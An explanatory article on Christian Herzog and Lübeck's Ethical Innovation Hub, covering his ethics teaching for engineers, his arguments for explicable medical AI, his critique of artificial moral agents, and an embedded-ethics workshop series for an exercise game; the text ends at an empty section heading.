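# Christian Herzog and the Ethical Innovation Hub in Lübeck: ethics in the development of medical technology

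## Herzog, the Ethical Innovation Hub and its teaching

Christian Herzog is a German control engineer who became an ethicist of technology. He is professor of ethical, legal and social aspects of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Lübeck, which specialises in medicine and the life sciences, and heads a research group there, the Ethical Innovation Hub. The group works with engineers while they are designing a product, most often a medical one, because an ethical objection can still change the design at that stage.

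Much of this work is called responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach in which developers are expected to anticipate a product's effects, include the people it will affect, reflect on their own aims and respond to what they learn. For example, a team designing a fall alarm for nursing homes would ask residents, before building the first prototype, whether they would accept sensors in their bedrooms, and would change the plan if they would not. In *Before Responsible Innovation*, Stone, Marin and van Grunsven (2020) describe RRI as a forward-looking approach in which ethics belongs within the practice of innovation and can align technology with what society values.

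Embedded ethics is one way to organise this. Ethicists and developers work together on ethical questions throughout a project instead of waiting to review a finished product. For instance, the University of Oldenburg describes a project in which ethicists accompany the development of game-based mental health technologies and examine whether these could stigmatise people. The Lübeck group has tried the method on an exercise game.

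Both approaches address the principles-to-practice gap, the distance between general ethical principles for AI and what developers do in a given project. The developers of a skin cancer detector may all agree that it should be fair but not know how many images of dark skin the training data must contain.

### From control engineering to ethics

In *Christian Herzog*, an alumni interview from Hamburg University of Technology (TU Hamburg), Herzog recalls choosing the university because he wanted to understand complex technical systems as a whole, including their subsystems and how these interact. He took a bachelor's degree in general engineering science there in 2008, a master's in mechatronics in 2011 and a doctorate in control theory in 2015. His doctoral research dealt with robust control, which uses methods that keep a system stable even when engineers do not know its behaviour exactly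 or its parameters shift.

According to the curriculum vitae in the Ethical Innovation Hub's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Christian Herzog*, Herzog was a founding member in 2010 of Blue Engineering, a Hamburg group in which students taught other students about the social and ecological responsibility of engineers. In April 2015 he moved to Lübeck's Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine to work on inference algorithms, which draw conclusions from uncertain data. He told TU Hamburg that he soon missed the ethical side in his teaching there, and that in Lübeck "all doors were open". From 2016 he shifted his research towards the ethics of engineering and AI. He earned a master's degree in applied and professional ethics from the University of Leeds between 2018 and 2020.

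He has led the Hub since January 2020. He took up the professorship on 1 June 2023, one of twelve AI professorships that the state of Schleswig-Holstein funds, according to the Ethical Innovation Hub's *Ethical Innovation Letter 2/2023* (2023). His listed research interests still include engineering work on interpretable probabilistic graphical models, a family of statistical methods.

### The Hub's founding idea and organisation

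The Hub dates from 2020. Its founding idea, set out in its *Why Ethics of Innovation?*, is to treat ethical aims as an impetus for innovation and to consider ethical, legal and social aspects from the start of a development. Ethics of technology has often meant analysing a technology that already exists. *Why Ethics of Innovation?* also concludes that the process of innovating needs as much ethical attention as the product does, so developers should involve everyone with a stake and keep the discussion open to criticism.

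This ambitious claim could mean that ethicists improve projects that engineers or founders have already begun or, more strongly, that an ethical aim is the reason a project exists. Most of the teaching below fits the weaker reading, since the students work with companies that already have a business idea.

Two institutes run the Hub jointly, bringing engineers and humanities scholars into one group: the Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine, under Philipp Rostalski, and the Institute for the History of Medicine and Science Studies, under the physician and historian Cornelius Borck. The group is small. The Ethical Innovation Hub's *Current Team Members* lists three people (Herzog, Bastian Kabuth and Arne Sonar), while its *EIH Team Members* lists eight, including Sabrina Blank, who has published with Herzog. Neither list is dated. The university was still recruiting at the end of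 2025, and one of the posts it advertised, in the University of Lübeck's *Wissenschaftliche/r Mitarbeiter/in (m/w/d)* (2025), runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and lets its holder qualify for a professorship.

The Hub works mainly in medicine, but also in other fields. In a project on digital public services, it joined the City of Lübeck and a software company, among others, to give citizens more control over their dealings with government online. The Hub's *DigS-Gov* puts its share of the funding at 180,000 of 750,000 euros. A state grant of about 350,000 euros, announced in the Hub's *Ethical Innovation Letter 01/2022* (2022), pays for SERAI, short for "Systems Engineering for Ethical Requirements in Artificial Intelligence". Systems engineers turn the needs of users into a list of requirements and check the design against it. Kabuth and Herzog ask when ethical demands can enter that list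 and how to word them. They plan to publish teaching materials and guidelines for industry.

### Ethics courses for engineers

Herzog's elective seminar at Lübeck, "Ethics of Innovative Technologies", took about 15 students at a time. They read technical and social science texts, learned enough ethical theory to share a vocabulary, and spent most of the time in discussion. The University of Lübeck's *Ethics of Innovative Technologies* lists self-driving cars, robots in therapy and care, and algorithms that learn prejudice from biased data as example topics. The seminar won the Walter Dosch Teaching Award 2017. According to the University of Lübeck's *Dr.-Ing. Christian Herzog Receives the Walter-Dosch Teaching Award 2017*, the prize goes each semester to the lecturer whose course scores best in student evaluations. The award is therefore evidence that students liked the seminar, but only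 weak evidence of what they learned.

Lübeck and the University of Magdeburg then ran a course focused on medical technology. *Ethics as an Essential Teaching Element for Innovative Medical Technology Engineering Education* (Herzog and Friebe, 2019), presented at a biomedical engineering conference in Berlin, describes the course's syllabus and teaching concept.

The larger change came when the degree programme in robotics and autonomous systems made ethics compulsory. In the winter term of 2020/21 the elective became "Ethics of Technology", a third-semester course for up to 60 students. Herzog rebuilt it around challenge-based learning, in which students find and define a problem in a real situation and then work out what to do about it. *Three European Experiences of Cocreating Ethical Solutions to Real-World Problems* (Martin, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) documents this first run alongside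 courses in Eindhoven and Barcelona. It contrasts challenge-based learning with the traditional method, in which students resolve an invented dilemma, such as a conflict of interest or a gift from a supplier, by consulting a professional code or an ethical theory. Such exercises train an individual to avoid wrongdoing but give little practice in deciding, with colleagues and under constraints, how a product should work.

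Five start-ups from Gateway49, an accelerator in Lübeck, supplied the real situations. Two of them worked on medical technology. mobOx was developing a mobile blood analyser for emergency services, and ReHero was developing an armband that recognises slight or merely intended hand movements and gives patients in rehabilitation positive feedback. The others worked on food waste, navigation on rough roads and camera surveillance in cities.

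The term began with three meetings on the basics of technology ethics. Students prepared the material at home and used the meetings for discussion. Sessions on ethical topics then alternated with seven 45-minute meetings with the companies. Students brought questions, teaching assistants moderated, and the founders answered as fully as they could without revealing their intellectual property. Every two weeks, each group summarized on a single slide how the current topic related to its company. At that stage, the teachers wanted students to describe problems in detail but not yet propose solutions.

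The main assignment was a report for the company. The solutions it proposed did not have to be technical, but they had to suit a firm with little money and few staff. Each group wrote the introduction and conclusion together, about 500 words each, and every member added a chapter of about 1,250 words. Students could submit a practice chapter before Christmas for a trial grade. The teachers marked clarity and structure, use of literature, and independent critical analysis. The companies took no part in grading. After feedback, the groups revised their reports and condensed them into posters for a public exhibition.

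Herzog (2022) justifies this design by arguing that economic pressure and excessive faith in technical fixes easily push ethical considerations aside, and that engineers can rely on their ability to reflect under such pressure only if they have practised it. He wants the method to complement theory teaching, not replace it. Herzog and Diebel-Fischer (2022), in *Teaching Ethics Through the Back Door?*, go further. They say that knowing ethical theories is neither necessary nor sufficient for being good, and that nothing guarantees such knowledge will override attitudes students have picked up during their training. They propose teaching assemblage theory, which treats people and technical objects as parts of one changeable arrangement. On this view, neither technology nor society fully controls how the other develops. They expect engineers who see this to also see how far their own influence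 reaches, and so accept responsibility for it. That last step is a psychological prediction, which they support with conceptual argument, not a trial.

### What the course studies found

Students at Lübeck most often praised the company projects and the freedom to choose a challenge that interested them. They criticised unclear assignments and the lack of time for deeper discussion. Martin and colleagues report that, in the final evaluation, interest in the subject unexpectedly fell from a mean rating of 2.7 before the course to 3.12 after it. They do not explain the scale, but since they call the change a decrease, lower numbers must mean greater interest.

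Chance alone could well have produced the drop of 0.42. The ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.49 and 1.42, so even if all 60 students answered, the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors when the ratings are treated as two independent sets. The study also has no comparison group, and the pandemic had forced the course online. Martin and colleagues suspect that frustration caused the drop, because engineering students tend to prefer certainty and the challenges had no clear-cut answer. They consider some of this frustration useful, since engineers meet open questions at work, and recommend clearer instructions to remove the avoidable part.

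Some student groups began with harsh objections to their company's plans, but these faded after the founders described regulation, tight finances and the other troubles of a small firm. Teachers then had to encourage students to stay critical and not soften reasonable points in advance. By the end of term, most groups seemed to have settled into the role of "critical friends". Regular contact helps students understand a company but also makes them likely to sympathise with it, and an ethicist who spends months with a development team faces the same risk.

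Martin and colleagues did not test whether students reasoned better about ethics after the course than before it, and no published study shows that the Lübeck courses change how graduates later work. The nearest controlled evidence comes from Eindhoven, where *Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course* (Bombaerts, Doulougeri and colleagues, 2021) compared a challenge-based version of an ethics course with one that used real cases at a distance. According to Martin and colleagues' summary, the challenge-based version strengthened students' intrinsic motivation, but students felt poorly supported when teachers nudged them towards technical solutions. Motivation matters in a compulsory course, but an increase in it does not show that students became more competent.

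The workload is also an open issue, because the format needs more staff than lectures do. Herzog had fewer teaching assistants than his colleagues elsewhere and no dedicated room, so much of the extra work fell on him. In *Everything you Want to Know and Never Dared to ask*, Herzog, Blank and colleagues (2022) turned the experience into a practical guide for teachers, with advice on choosing learning objectives, finding partner companies and keeping students both cooperative and critical. They concede that best practice for such courses remains unclear in many respects.

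A newer project, Life Labs, could supply some of the missing evidence. A German foundation for innovation in university teaching finances the project, which is to link Lübeck's existing research laboratories into a teaching network so that students learn close to current research. The University of Lübeck's *Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiterin (m/w/d)* (2025) advertised a part-time post on the project at the Hub from January 2026 to the end of 2029, with a possible extension into 2031 if an interim evaluation goes well. The postholder is to develop, try out and evaluate elements of ethical reflection for laboratory teaching. One research question is whether learning in such laboratories affects how students understand their changing professional roles towards patients.

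### Public lectures, start-ups and the state

The Hub created the Virtual Ethical Innovation Lectures for engineers who have already graduated and will not take a third-semester course, and for anyone else who is interested. In *A Virtual Ethical Innovation Lecture as a Resource for Connecting Researchers*, Herzog (2020) names engineering academics, technology companies and engineering students as the audience, and recalls from his own experience how much effort it can take to open one's mind to another discipline. The format keeps that effort low. Each session is a short online talk that assumes no prior knowledge, followed by questions and later by a written summary and a recording. An early session covered the Swiss Federal Railways' app for barrier-free travel information. The programme for the winter of 2023/24 ranged from the legitimacy of algorithms to building an electronic health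 register in Germany.

Other events are for the people of Lübeck. In April 2021 the University of Lübeck and TH Lübeck, the city's university of applied sciences, opened a public series on machines and morality. They announced in *Maschinen und Moral 2021* (2021) that the series would show how ethics can drive innovation, which is also the Hub's founding idea. In the summer of 2022 the Hub took part in three evenings at St. Petri on climate, the body and culture. Midwifery students joined the panel on the body.

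Herzog also advises start-ups on ethical questions as a volunteer mentor at the accelerator Gateway49. The University of Lübeck's *The IME's Christian Herzog is a mentor for ethical innovation* reports that a group of start-ups there agreed to lend their business cases to students in the course. Companies gave their time without pay and received an ethical analysis in return. Martin and colleagues do not report whether any of them changed a product because of the analysis.

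His advisory work for public bodies began with an ethics forum of the Lübeck chamber of commerce and industry, on which he sat in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 he joined a working group on AI at the German Institute for Standardization. He has been a member of the Schleswig-Holstein government's expert council on AI and society since June 2020; his curriculum vitae lists no end date. The same state finances his professorship and awarded the SERAI grant, so he advises a government that partly funds his research. In 2023 he, Blank and their colleague Robin Preiß ran a workshop at the state's fourth AI conference on what would make AI development in northern Germany trustworthy. The participants came from many different backgrounds, and they ran out of time before they had finished the discussion.

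## Explanation and responsibility in medical AI: Herzog's arguments since 2019

Most of Herzog's own writing on medicine concerns software whose results its users cannot explain. Engineers might, for example, give a program thousands of heart recordings with the correct diagnoses, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match them. It may then diagnose very accurately, but a cardiologist cannot tell from the numbers why it made a particular diagnosis. Herzog thinks physicians and patients need such reasons, and he argues mainly from the good that explanations do. In a companion paper he adds that leaving people without them can be wrong in itself, even when the treatment works.

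### Six sources of opacity

*Technological Opacity of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Herzog, 2019) begins with Herzog's own discipline, control engineering. Control engineers like to call automatic control a hidden technology because it keeps power grids and factories running without anyone noticing. Herzog admits that the phrase appeals to him, but he recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that a controller can compensate for a fault so well that operators notice the fault only when it is beyond their control.

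The paper sorts the ways a technology can be opaque, meaning hidden in some respect from people it concerns. Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, had already described secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and complexity, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor had described unforeseen social effects. Herzog added the types in the last two rows of the table.

| Source of opacity | Example from healthcare |
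|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | A company keeps its diagnostic algorithm secret or blocks access to the raw images |
| Lack of technical knowledge | Patients agree to home monitoring without grasping what it involves |
| Technical complexity | Not even the developers can say how a neural network reached its result |
| Unforeseen social effects | Patients may have to give up privacy to be sure of equally good treatment |
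| Work across disciplines | Electronic health records in the United States added to physicians' workload and stress |
| The process around the technology | A heart-recording tool finds only the conditions its makers had in mind |

Suppose a hospital introduces the heart-recording tool to save money, and the tool checks each recording for one kind of irregular rhythm. A cardiologist reading the same recording might have noticed signs of another disease by chance, but now no cardiologist reads it. The patient goes home believing their heart has been fully checked. Explaining the tool's result would not help, because the problem is what the tool never checked for. Herzog therefore wants diagnostic tools to cover as much as possible, which he concedes is harder than the advertising suggests. He also wants developers to cooperate closely with a wide range of people, as RRI requires.

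Explanation mainly addresses the opacity that comes from complexity. Herzog saw a limit even there, since developers may be able to explain what a finished program does without knowing why its training succeeded.

### From explainability to explicability

Herzog's main statement of his position is *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* (2022), which starts from the choice of "explicable" over "explainable". Software is explainable if some method makes its output understandable, for instance by colouring the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result. Explicability is broader. Luciano Floridi and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, use the word for a principle that combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They place it beside the four established principles of medical ethics, which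 are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly.

A coloured X-ray partly explains how the software works but doesn't show who is responsible. Herzog's first premise is that people must receive information in a form that lets them use the tool accountably. The principle's two halves, intelligibility and accountability, are separable, since a manufacturer could accept liability for a program that nobody understands. Herzog connects them by treating intelligibility as a means to accountability. A physician who cannot tell why a program recommends an operation can give no medical reason for following the recommendation except the program's track record.

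The next premise concerns the consultation, where Herzog expects explanations of a program's recommendations to support shared decisions and treatments that suit a patient's way of life. He also expects patients to follow such treatments more reliably. In one of the article's examples, a program recommends a treatment and gives its grounds, so that the physician can disagree and choose an alternative. To fill in the case, suppose it recommends a drug against blood clots for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and shows that a high blood pressure reading weighed heavily. The physician knows that the patient had just run up the stairs when the nurse took that reading. She measures again, and the estimated risk falls. The patient, a roofer who worries about bleeding after an injury, can now weigh the corrected risk against that danger. Without the grounds, the physician could only have accepted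 or ignored the recommendation.

His third premise concerns medical knowledge, beyond the care of a single patient. When physicians see the reasons for a recommendation, they can compare them with their own experience and tell researchers where the two conflict. Researchers can then improve both the program and the medicine behind it. Physicians might use an inexplicable program with good results for years without learning anything from it. Herzog had already warned in 2019 that diagnostic knowledge could pass from physicians to technology companies and become unavailable for teaching.

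From these premises Herzog concludes that explicable AI strengthens patients' autonomy, their wellbeing and fairness. Because the argument makes the value of explanation depend on its effects, it is open to critics who see no need for an extra principle. They reason that if explicability matters only because it serves the other four principles, physicians can apply those four directly. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine*, answers these critics and defends explicability as a fifth principle. Herzog's argument does not depend on the outcome of that dispute, since explanations could be worth demanding even if they matter only because they serve other principles, but it does depend on explanations actually having the effects he describes.

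Engineers distinguish black-box models, whose workings nobody can read directly, from white-box models, which an expert can inspect step by step. The probabilistic graphical models in Herzog's own engineering research are white-box models. In his comment *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* (2021), Herzog warns against assuming that physicians will understand such models better. Developers of black-box models can choose from attractive, partly standardised tools that produce explanations for users, while white-box models lack comparable tools. A nurse may therefore get a clear picture from a black-box model and a page of conditional probabilities from a white-box one. Herzog asks for research that would make white-box models usable in practice, since they offer richer knowledge but take more effort.

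### "Whatever heals is right"

Herzog uses this phrase for the view he opposes. The philosopher Alex John London is its most prominent defender, although his version is more careful than the slogan. *"Just" Accuracy?* recounts his argument that uncertainty pervades medicine and that physicians often cannot explain how or why a treatment works. Aspirin was on sale for some seventy years before researchers discovered its mechanism. In his view, evidence that patients do better with a treatment justifies its use, and a trial can provide the same evidence for a program. If the program then saves more lives than physicians do without it, a hospital that rejects it because it lacks an explanation lets patients die who could have been saved.

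A 2025 literature review, which searched six databases, adds comparisons from everyday practice. Physicians diagnose idiopathic diseases, whose cause is by definition unknown, and patients still give valid consent to treatment. Physicians also reach some diagnoses by excluding every alternative, and they follow clinical guidelines. The reviewers infer that a physician can act with due diligence while using a tool that nobody can explain, but they discourage black-box programs that act on their own. In their view, many defenders of explainability fail to distinguish the two cases and so blame opacity for harms that come from removing the physician.

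This is a serious objection to any general ban on unexplained tools. It also has some force in the roofer's case, because an attentive physician might have repeated the blood pressure reading anyway. Still, a trial measures a program's average performance in patients like those who took part. The physician has to decide whether a particular patient is an exception, and knowing the reasons for a recommendation can help. A drug's known side effects and contraindications also give physicians some guidance even when its mechanism is obscure, while a program's recommendation without reasons gives them less.

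Whether explanations help in practice is disputed. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a systematic review of arguments about decision support systems, records the objection that after-the-fact explanations add new uncertainty and may cause false confidence. The worry is that such an explanation, produced by a second method applied to the finished program, may misrepresent how the program reached its result. A plausible but wrong explanation could then persuade a physician to accept a mistake. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such explanations. It cites research reporting that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI and that explainable AI improves the performance of people who work with it. Herzog rests much of his case on what explanations do for physicians, so results like these matter more to it than further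 conceptual argument.

Accuracy also leaves some questions of fairness open. *"Just" Accuracy?* accepts much of London's view but argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who does not get the last intensive care bed can reasonably ask why, and the program's success rate does not explain the decision.

Herzog's argument about medical knowledge is harder for London's side to answer, because a tool can pass every trial without anyone learning anything from it. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than Herzog might want. A hospital could use a proven opaque program now while researchers work on explaining it, much as physicians used aspirin while pharmacologists looked for its mechanism.

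### Ratti's reply: explanation as an interface

Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher of science, replied to Herzog in 2022 in the same journal. He agrees with the article and wants to generalize its idea of explicable AI as an "explanatory interface". He is unconvinced by the usual view that the purpose of such an interface is to make AI trustworthy. He holds that trust exists only between people, which would include patients' trust in the makers of medical AI, and that people merely rely on tools.

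Ratti's own answer separates what a tool does from the purpose it serves. An electric screwdriver turns screws, and its owner may use it to hang paintings. Similarly, a diagnostic program sorts images, and pathologists use it to reach a diagnosis. Ratti's example is LYNA, a Google program that examines lymph nodes for signs that a cancer has spread and labels them "metastatic" or "not metastatic". A pathologist has to combine this result with the patient's history, a physical examination and other tests, which is hard to do with the label alone. An explanatory display can show how strongly each pixel influenced the result. The pathologist can then look at the cells in the most influential areas, recognise their type and rule out some hypotheses. Ratti insists that the program's result remains one piece of evidence among others.

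The reply gives Herzog's demand a clearer test, under which an explanation is good if it helps people fit the program's output into the reasoning they are already doing. This implies, though Ratti does not emphasize it, that different users need different explanations and that some need very little explanation.

Ratti also mentions an unresolved question that bears on Herzog's hopes for medical research. An explanation can describe how the program produced its output or the process in the body that produced the data. The pixel display describes how the program produced its output. It may reveal that the program relied on a stain on the slide, which is useful to know but doesn't help explain the cancer. Researchers who want to learn about the disease have to check whether the pattern in the program corresponds to a cause in the patient. Herzog had warned in 2019 that people who work with such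 systems may confuse correlation with causation.

### Opacity as epistemic oppression

If explanations were valuable only for their effects, a successful enough opaque program could make them unnecessary. In *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression*, Herzog (2022) looks for an objection to opaque programs that would hold even then. Epistemic oppression is the persistent exclusion of people from producing knowledge. The philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguishes three orders of this exclusion by how deep a change would be needed to end it.

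In first-order exclusion, a community has suitable concepts but applies them unfairly. A physician who knows what severe pain is may still disbelieve a woman who reports it. The remedy is to give her the credibility she deserves. In second-order exclusion, the shared concepts have gaps. Patients whose condition medicine has not yet named struggle to explain it even to a sympathetic physician, and the community needs new concepts. Third-order exclusion concerns the whole framework by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. If a clinic accepts only what it can enter into a database, it disregards what a patient has learned from twenty years of living with a disease, and collecting more data of the approved sort will not change that. According to Dotson, this third order does not reduce to social or political oppression. A society could remove unequal power and prejudice and still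 have a framework that shuts people out.

Herzog claims that inexplicable AI may, under certain conditions, amount to exclusion of this third order. Patients and health professionals, who normally work out a decision together, are both at risk. If a program makes a recommendation without giving reasons, the nurse who has observed the patient all week and the patient who knows which side effects are bearable have no argument to respond to. Herzog considers this wrong in itself and contrary to the World Health Organization's broad understanding of health. He also thinks the short-term benefits of opaque tools should not outweigh the long-term promise of medicine centred on individual patients.

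The argument from opacity to oppression holds only under those conditions. Most patients don't understand the chemistry of a blood test, but they can discuss its result with a physician and decide against treatment. They can discuss an opaque risk score in the same way. Patients are excluded when staff treat the score as final, or when nothing the patient says can affect the decision. A fully transparent formula can also exclude patients if it doesn't account for what they value. Opacity makes exclusion easier and also harder to detect, but whether exclusion occurs depends on how the hospital uses the program.

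In *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, Herzog and Jason Branford (2025) examine the relationships through which patients, staff and researchers share knowledge. They describe decision support systems as mediators in these relationships and want developers to make including people's knowledge a guiding aim. This knowledge covers a patient's daily life, values, idea of good health and ways of coping with disease. They regard its exclusion as structural, meaning that it can occur even if every physician involved means well.

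Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, objects that Herzog, Branford and other writers have raised plausible suspicions but that evidence remains scarce. Epistemic injustice requires prejudice under Miranda Fricker's definition, the most common one. A physician who ignores a patient because a computer's output contradicts what the patient says may simply be relying too much on computers, which is a different fault. Hummel extends the demand for evidence to Dotson's account, which does not depend on prejudice. He also points out that discounting someone's view can be justified. Airline passengers have a deep interest in a safe flight, but this does not qualify them to fly the plane. If a program is more accurate than the people around it, preferring its answer to theirs may be reasonable.

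The comparison with the pilot works well for whether a lymph node contains cancer cells, but less well for whether six more months of life are worth a harsh treatment, because the patient knows more about that than anyone else. Herzog and Branford's argument is strongest when it concerns this kind of knowledge. Hummel goes further, however, and argues that even proven epistemic injustice might be acceptable if other goods, such as better care, outweigh it. This challenges the hope for an objection that holds however successful medical AI is, because something wrong in itself can still be the lesser wrong.

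### Physicians who answer for a program's advice

A physician remains responsible for a treatment even when a program suggested it. Herzog described in 2019 how this responsibility can become merely formal. Physicians may stop questioning programs that beat specialists in trials. A program's data may be outdated, incomplete or biased, for example because much medical data comes from intensive care, and physicians and developers may both be unable to see this. If the display is also overwhelming and hard to interpret, physicians may be unable to act responsibly. He wants them to understand the principles of the learning algorithms they use, but questions how much detail they can be expected to learn when they already have so much to know.

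Critics reply that explanations are not needed to settle who is responsible, an argument that also appears in the 2024 systematic review. A hospital can answer for choosing a program, the manufacturer for testing it, and a physician for using it on suitable patients. A court would then know whom to hold liable, but this division of responsibility would not help the physician notice that a particular recommendation is wrong, which is what worries Herzog.

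The question becomes more pressing if using AI becomes a professional duty. Some authors expect that physicians will soon be obliged to consult such tools because they represent the state of the art. Herzog and Branford dispute this. A physician under such a duty would have to justify every departure from the program's advice, which would be difficult without access to the grounds for that advice. Herzog's arguments imply that human oversight requires more than a physician's signature, because the physician must be able to understand the grounds of a recommendation well enough to contest it and must be free to reject it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) draw a similar connection between control and whose knowledge counts in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*.

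### Machines that make moral decisions

Herzog is even more sceptical about handing over moral judgement. He explains why in his 2021 article *Three risks that caution against a premature implementation of artificial moral agents*, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The University of Lübeck announced the article in *Two new articles by Christian Herzog available as open access*. An artificial moral agent here means a program whose moral evaluations people might act on. Herzog objects to companies selling immature versions of such programs, though not to scientists studying them, and he develops his objection with two thought experiments.

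In one, a chief executive buys a "moral replica", software that copies the executive's moral convictions and uses them to manage parts of the business. The executive can make far more decisions in the same time, which Herzog calls "moral efficiency". A replica would never resist an order, as human managers sometimes do because of their own convictions. People who can afford replicas would gain power over those who cannot.

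In the other thought experiment, everyone has a "moral calculator" that advises on moral questions. Pocket calculators did no great harm to mathematics, but Herzog argues that moral calculators are different because anyone can check a sum against agreed rules, whereas people disagree about morals and have no agreed standard for detecting errors. Users who want to save time will stop checking. If millions of them consult the same product, its limited stock of moral ideas will gradually shape their intuitions, and fewer people will notice what is missing. People may also come to judge moral agents only by their outputs and lose interest in intentions and character.

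The University of Lübeck describes the article as a plea for realism about how such machines would be used, and much of its argument does depend on economic assumptions. Herzog expects buyers to prefer profitable advice and sellers to stay just inside the law. Regulation might not help, because an official standard could entrench one moral framework. He suggests a moratorium until citizens, politicians and scientists have worked out suitable rules. The prediction that moral thought would narrow also assumes that a few uniform products would dominate and that people would talk less with one another about moral problems. Herzog concedes that the second assumption is speculation. A market with many different advisers, or advisers that present opposing arguments, might widen people's moral thinking instead.

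The second article in the announcement, on formal ethics, makes the related complaint that if experts write moral rules in mathematical notation, people who cannot read it lose their say.

Herzog had first put these concerns to his fellow control engineers in *Automating Morals* (2020), a paper for their world congress in Berlin. He argued that no sharp line separates automation in morally charged situations from a kind of automated moral deliberation, even if the two differ greatly technically and philosophically. An insulin pump with a fixed maximum dose and a program that ranks emergency patients might be near opposite ends of that range. He also looked for moral counterparts to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge's best-known example is that automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, which they are then out of practice at handling.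 Herzog concluded that control engineers have a professional duty to let others participate in their research and development.

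## An ethicist in the development team: the exercise game project

The Hub's most detailed account of its own method comes from a project on an exercise game for older adults. *Tailoring responsible research and innovation to the translational context* (Blank, Mason and colleagues, 2024) describes how an ethicist joined the developers, ran three workshops with them and helped them draft a plan for addressing the ethical problems they found. Translational research is joint work by universities and companies to turn research results into products. It usually depends on grants, and the partners stop working together when the money ends. A team therefore has little time for ethics, and the people who identify a problem may have left before anyone can solve it.

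### A game that corrects its players

The game was part of KI-SIGS ("AI space for intelligent health systems"), a consortium for medical AI in northern Germany. According to the Ethical Innovation Hub's *KI-SIGS*, the consortium had about 11 million euros, of which 200,000 went to the Hub. The federal government contributed 10 million. Universität Hamburg's *10-Millionen-Euro-Förderung für KI-SIGS bewilligt* (2019) names a Lübeck company, UniTransferKlinik, as the main applicant, alongside four universities and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Hamburg Business (2020) reported that nine application projects would use AI on practical medical problems, such as improving X-ray images and detecting crises in intensive care. The ethicists came from a platform that the Hub ran within KI-SIGS to advise on responsible innovation.

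The universities of Hamburg and Bremen developed the game with the companies SZENARIS and apoQlar, with support from a Hamburg hospital. They designed it mainly for people aged 55 to 67 who need help to stay fit and mobile but do not have a trainer or physiotherapist constantly with them. Software tracks the player's movements, and a virtual figure or a robot gives feedback on them. The University of Bremen's *KI-SIGS* explains that systems for recognising physiotherapy exercises often evaluate images from a stereoscopic camera, and that fixed rules, for example about an angle, can identify clear-cut exercises. If such a rule required a certain bend of the knee in a squat, the game would tell a player with arthritis to go lower even if she had good reason to stop earlier.

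### From a list of worries to a roadmap

Blank and colleagues followed the responsibility-by-design standard (CEN CWA 17796:2021), a European workshop agreement that sets out six steps for planning responsible innovation. The European research project PRISMA had already assessed the approach in nine companies, where it was applied to each company as a whole. The Lübeck ethicists applied it instead to one project whose members worked for several organisations.

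| Step in the standard | In the exercise game project |
|---|---|
| 1. Win the commitment of management | Several meetings to get acquainted and organise the work |
| 2. Analyse the ethical, legal and social context | Ethics Canvas workshop, 60 minutes |
| 3. Set priorities among risks, barriers, stakeholders and actions | Two roadmap workshops, 90 and 120 minutes |
| 4. Try out pilot actions and involve stakeholders | Still outstanding |
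| 5. Validate the roadmap's impact | Still outstanding |
| 6. Design the roadmap | Draft |

The first workshop took place online because of the pandemic. Participants used the Ethics Canvas, a worksheet with nine fields. The fields start with the people a product affects, move on to changes in behaviour, relationships and worldviews, and end with product failure, the use of resources and possible remedies. Participants need no training in ethics, and people from industry may recognise the layout from the Business Model Canvas. To save time, the group worked on six fields and used the remedies field only to prepare the next session.

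Everyone first wrote notes alone for 20 minutes, because an open discussion might have drowned out some contributions. For the next 25 minutes, one person at a time presented their notes and the others added only what was new. Participants then voted for the two most critical issues in each field and briefly discussed the result. Four of the six fields received 20 votes each, which suggests that about ten people voted.

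Participants gave the most votes, eight, to the concern that the software could misread a movement, correct it wrongly and harm the player. Elsewhere on the canvas, they raised related worries. They listed unhealthy exercise habits caused by wrong instructions under behaviour. Under worldviews, they gave five votes to a shift in authority if people come to assume that technology is the better judge of correct movement.

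After the workshop, the embedded ethicist sorted the issues and compared them with the literature on exercise games and AI. Other researchers had already described ineffective or harmful training. They had also recognized that having physiotherapists supervise the instructions, an obvious remedy, could put pressure on the physiotherapists, who would need technical skills and take on a different role. Blank and colleagues concluded that the team had anticipated at least the most critical aspects of such games. They call the comparison rough, and their conclusion may be a little generous, because the published list of issues does not name addiction, which the literature mentions. The closest entries are over-exhaustion and training beyond reasonable stress levels.

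In the second workshop, the team began the RRI roadmap, a chart that plots risks, barriers and actions against the time left until market launch. Each member wrote a vision for the project in one or two sentences, and the group voted on these and combined them. Two subgroups then collected milestones and listed what would drive or hinder responsible development. Users' trust in the game counted as both a driver and a hindrance, because the project would benefit from it but could not assume it.

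Before the third workshop, the embedded ethicist condensed the issues from the canvas into a shorter list of risks and barriers. An ethicist from outside the project checked that the list was still ethically meaningful and easy to understand. The team then discussed the list and spent 45 minutes deriving actions, each tied to a risk. It separated actions it could take during the project, if it had the resources, from those that would matter only if the game went on sale.

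Blank and colleagues only sketch the resulting actions, because their article is about the method. The risk of wrong corrections can illustrate the distinction. Developers could ask physiotherapists to rate a sample of the game's corrections during the project, but they could only start collecting injury reports from customers after the game's release.

### What the draft leaves open

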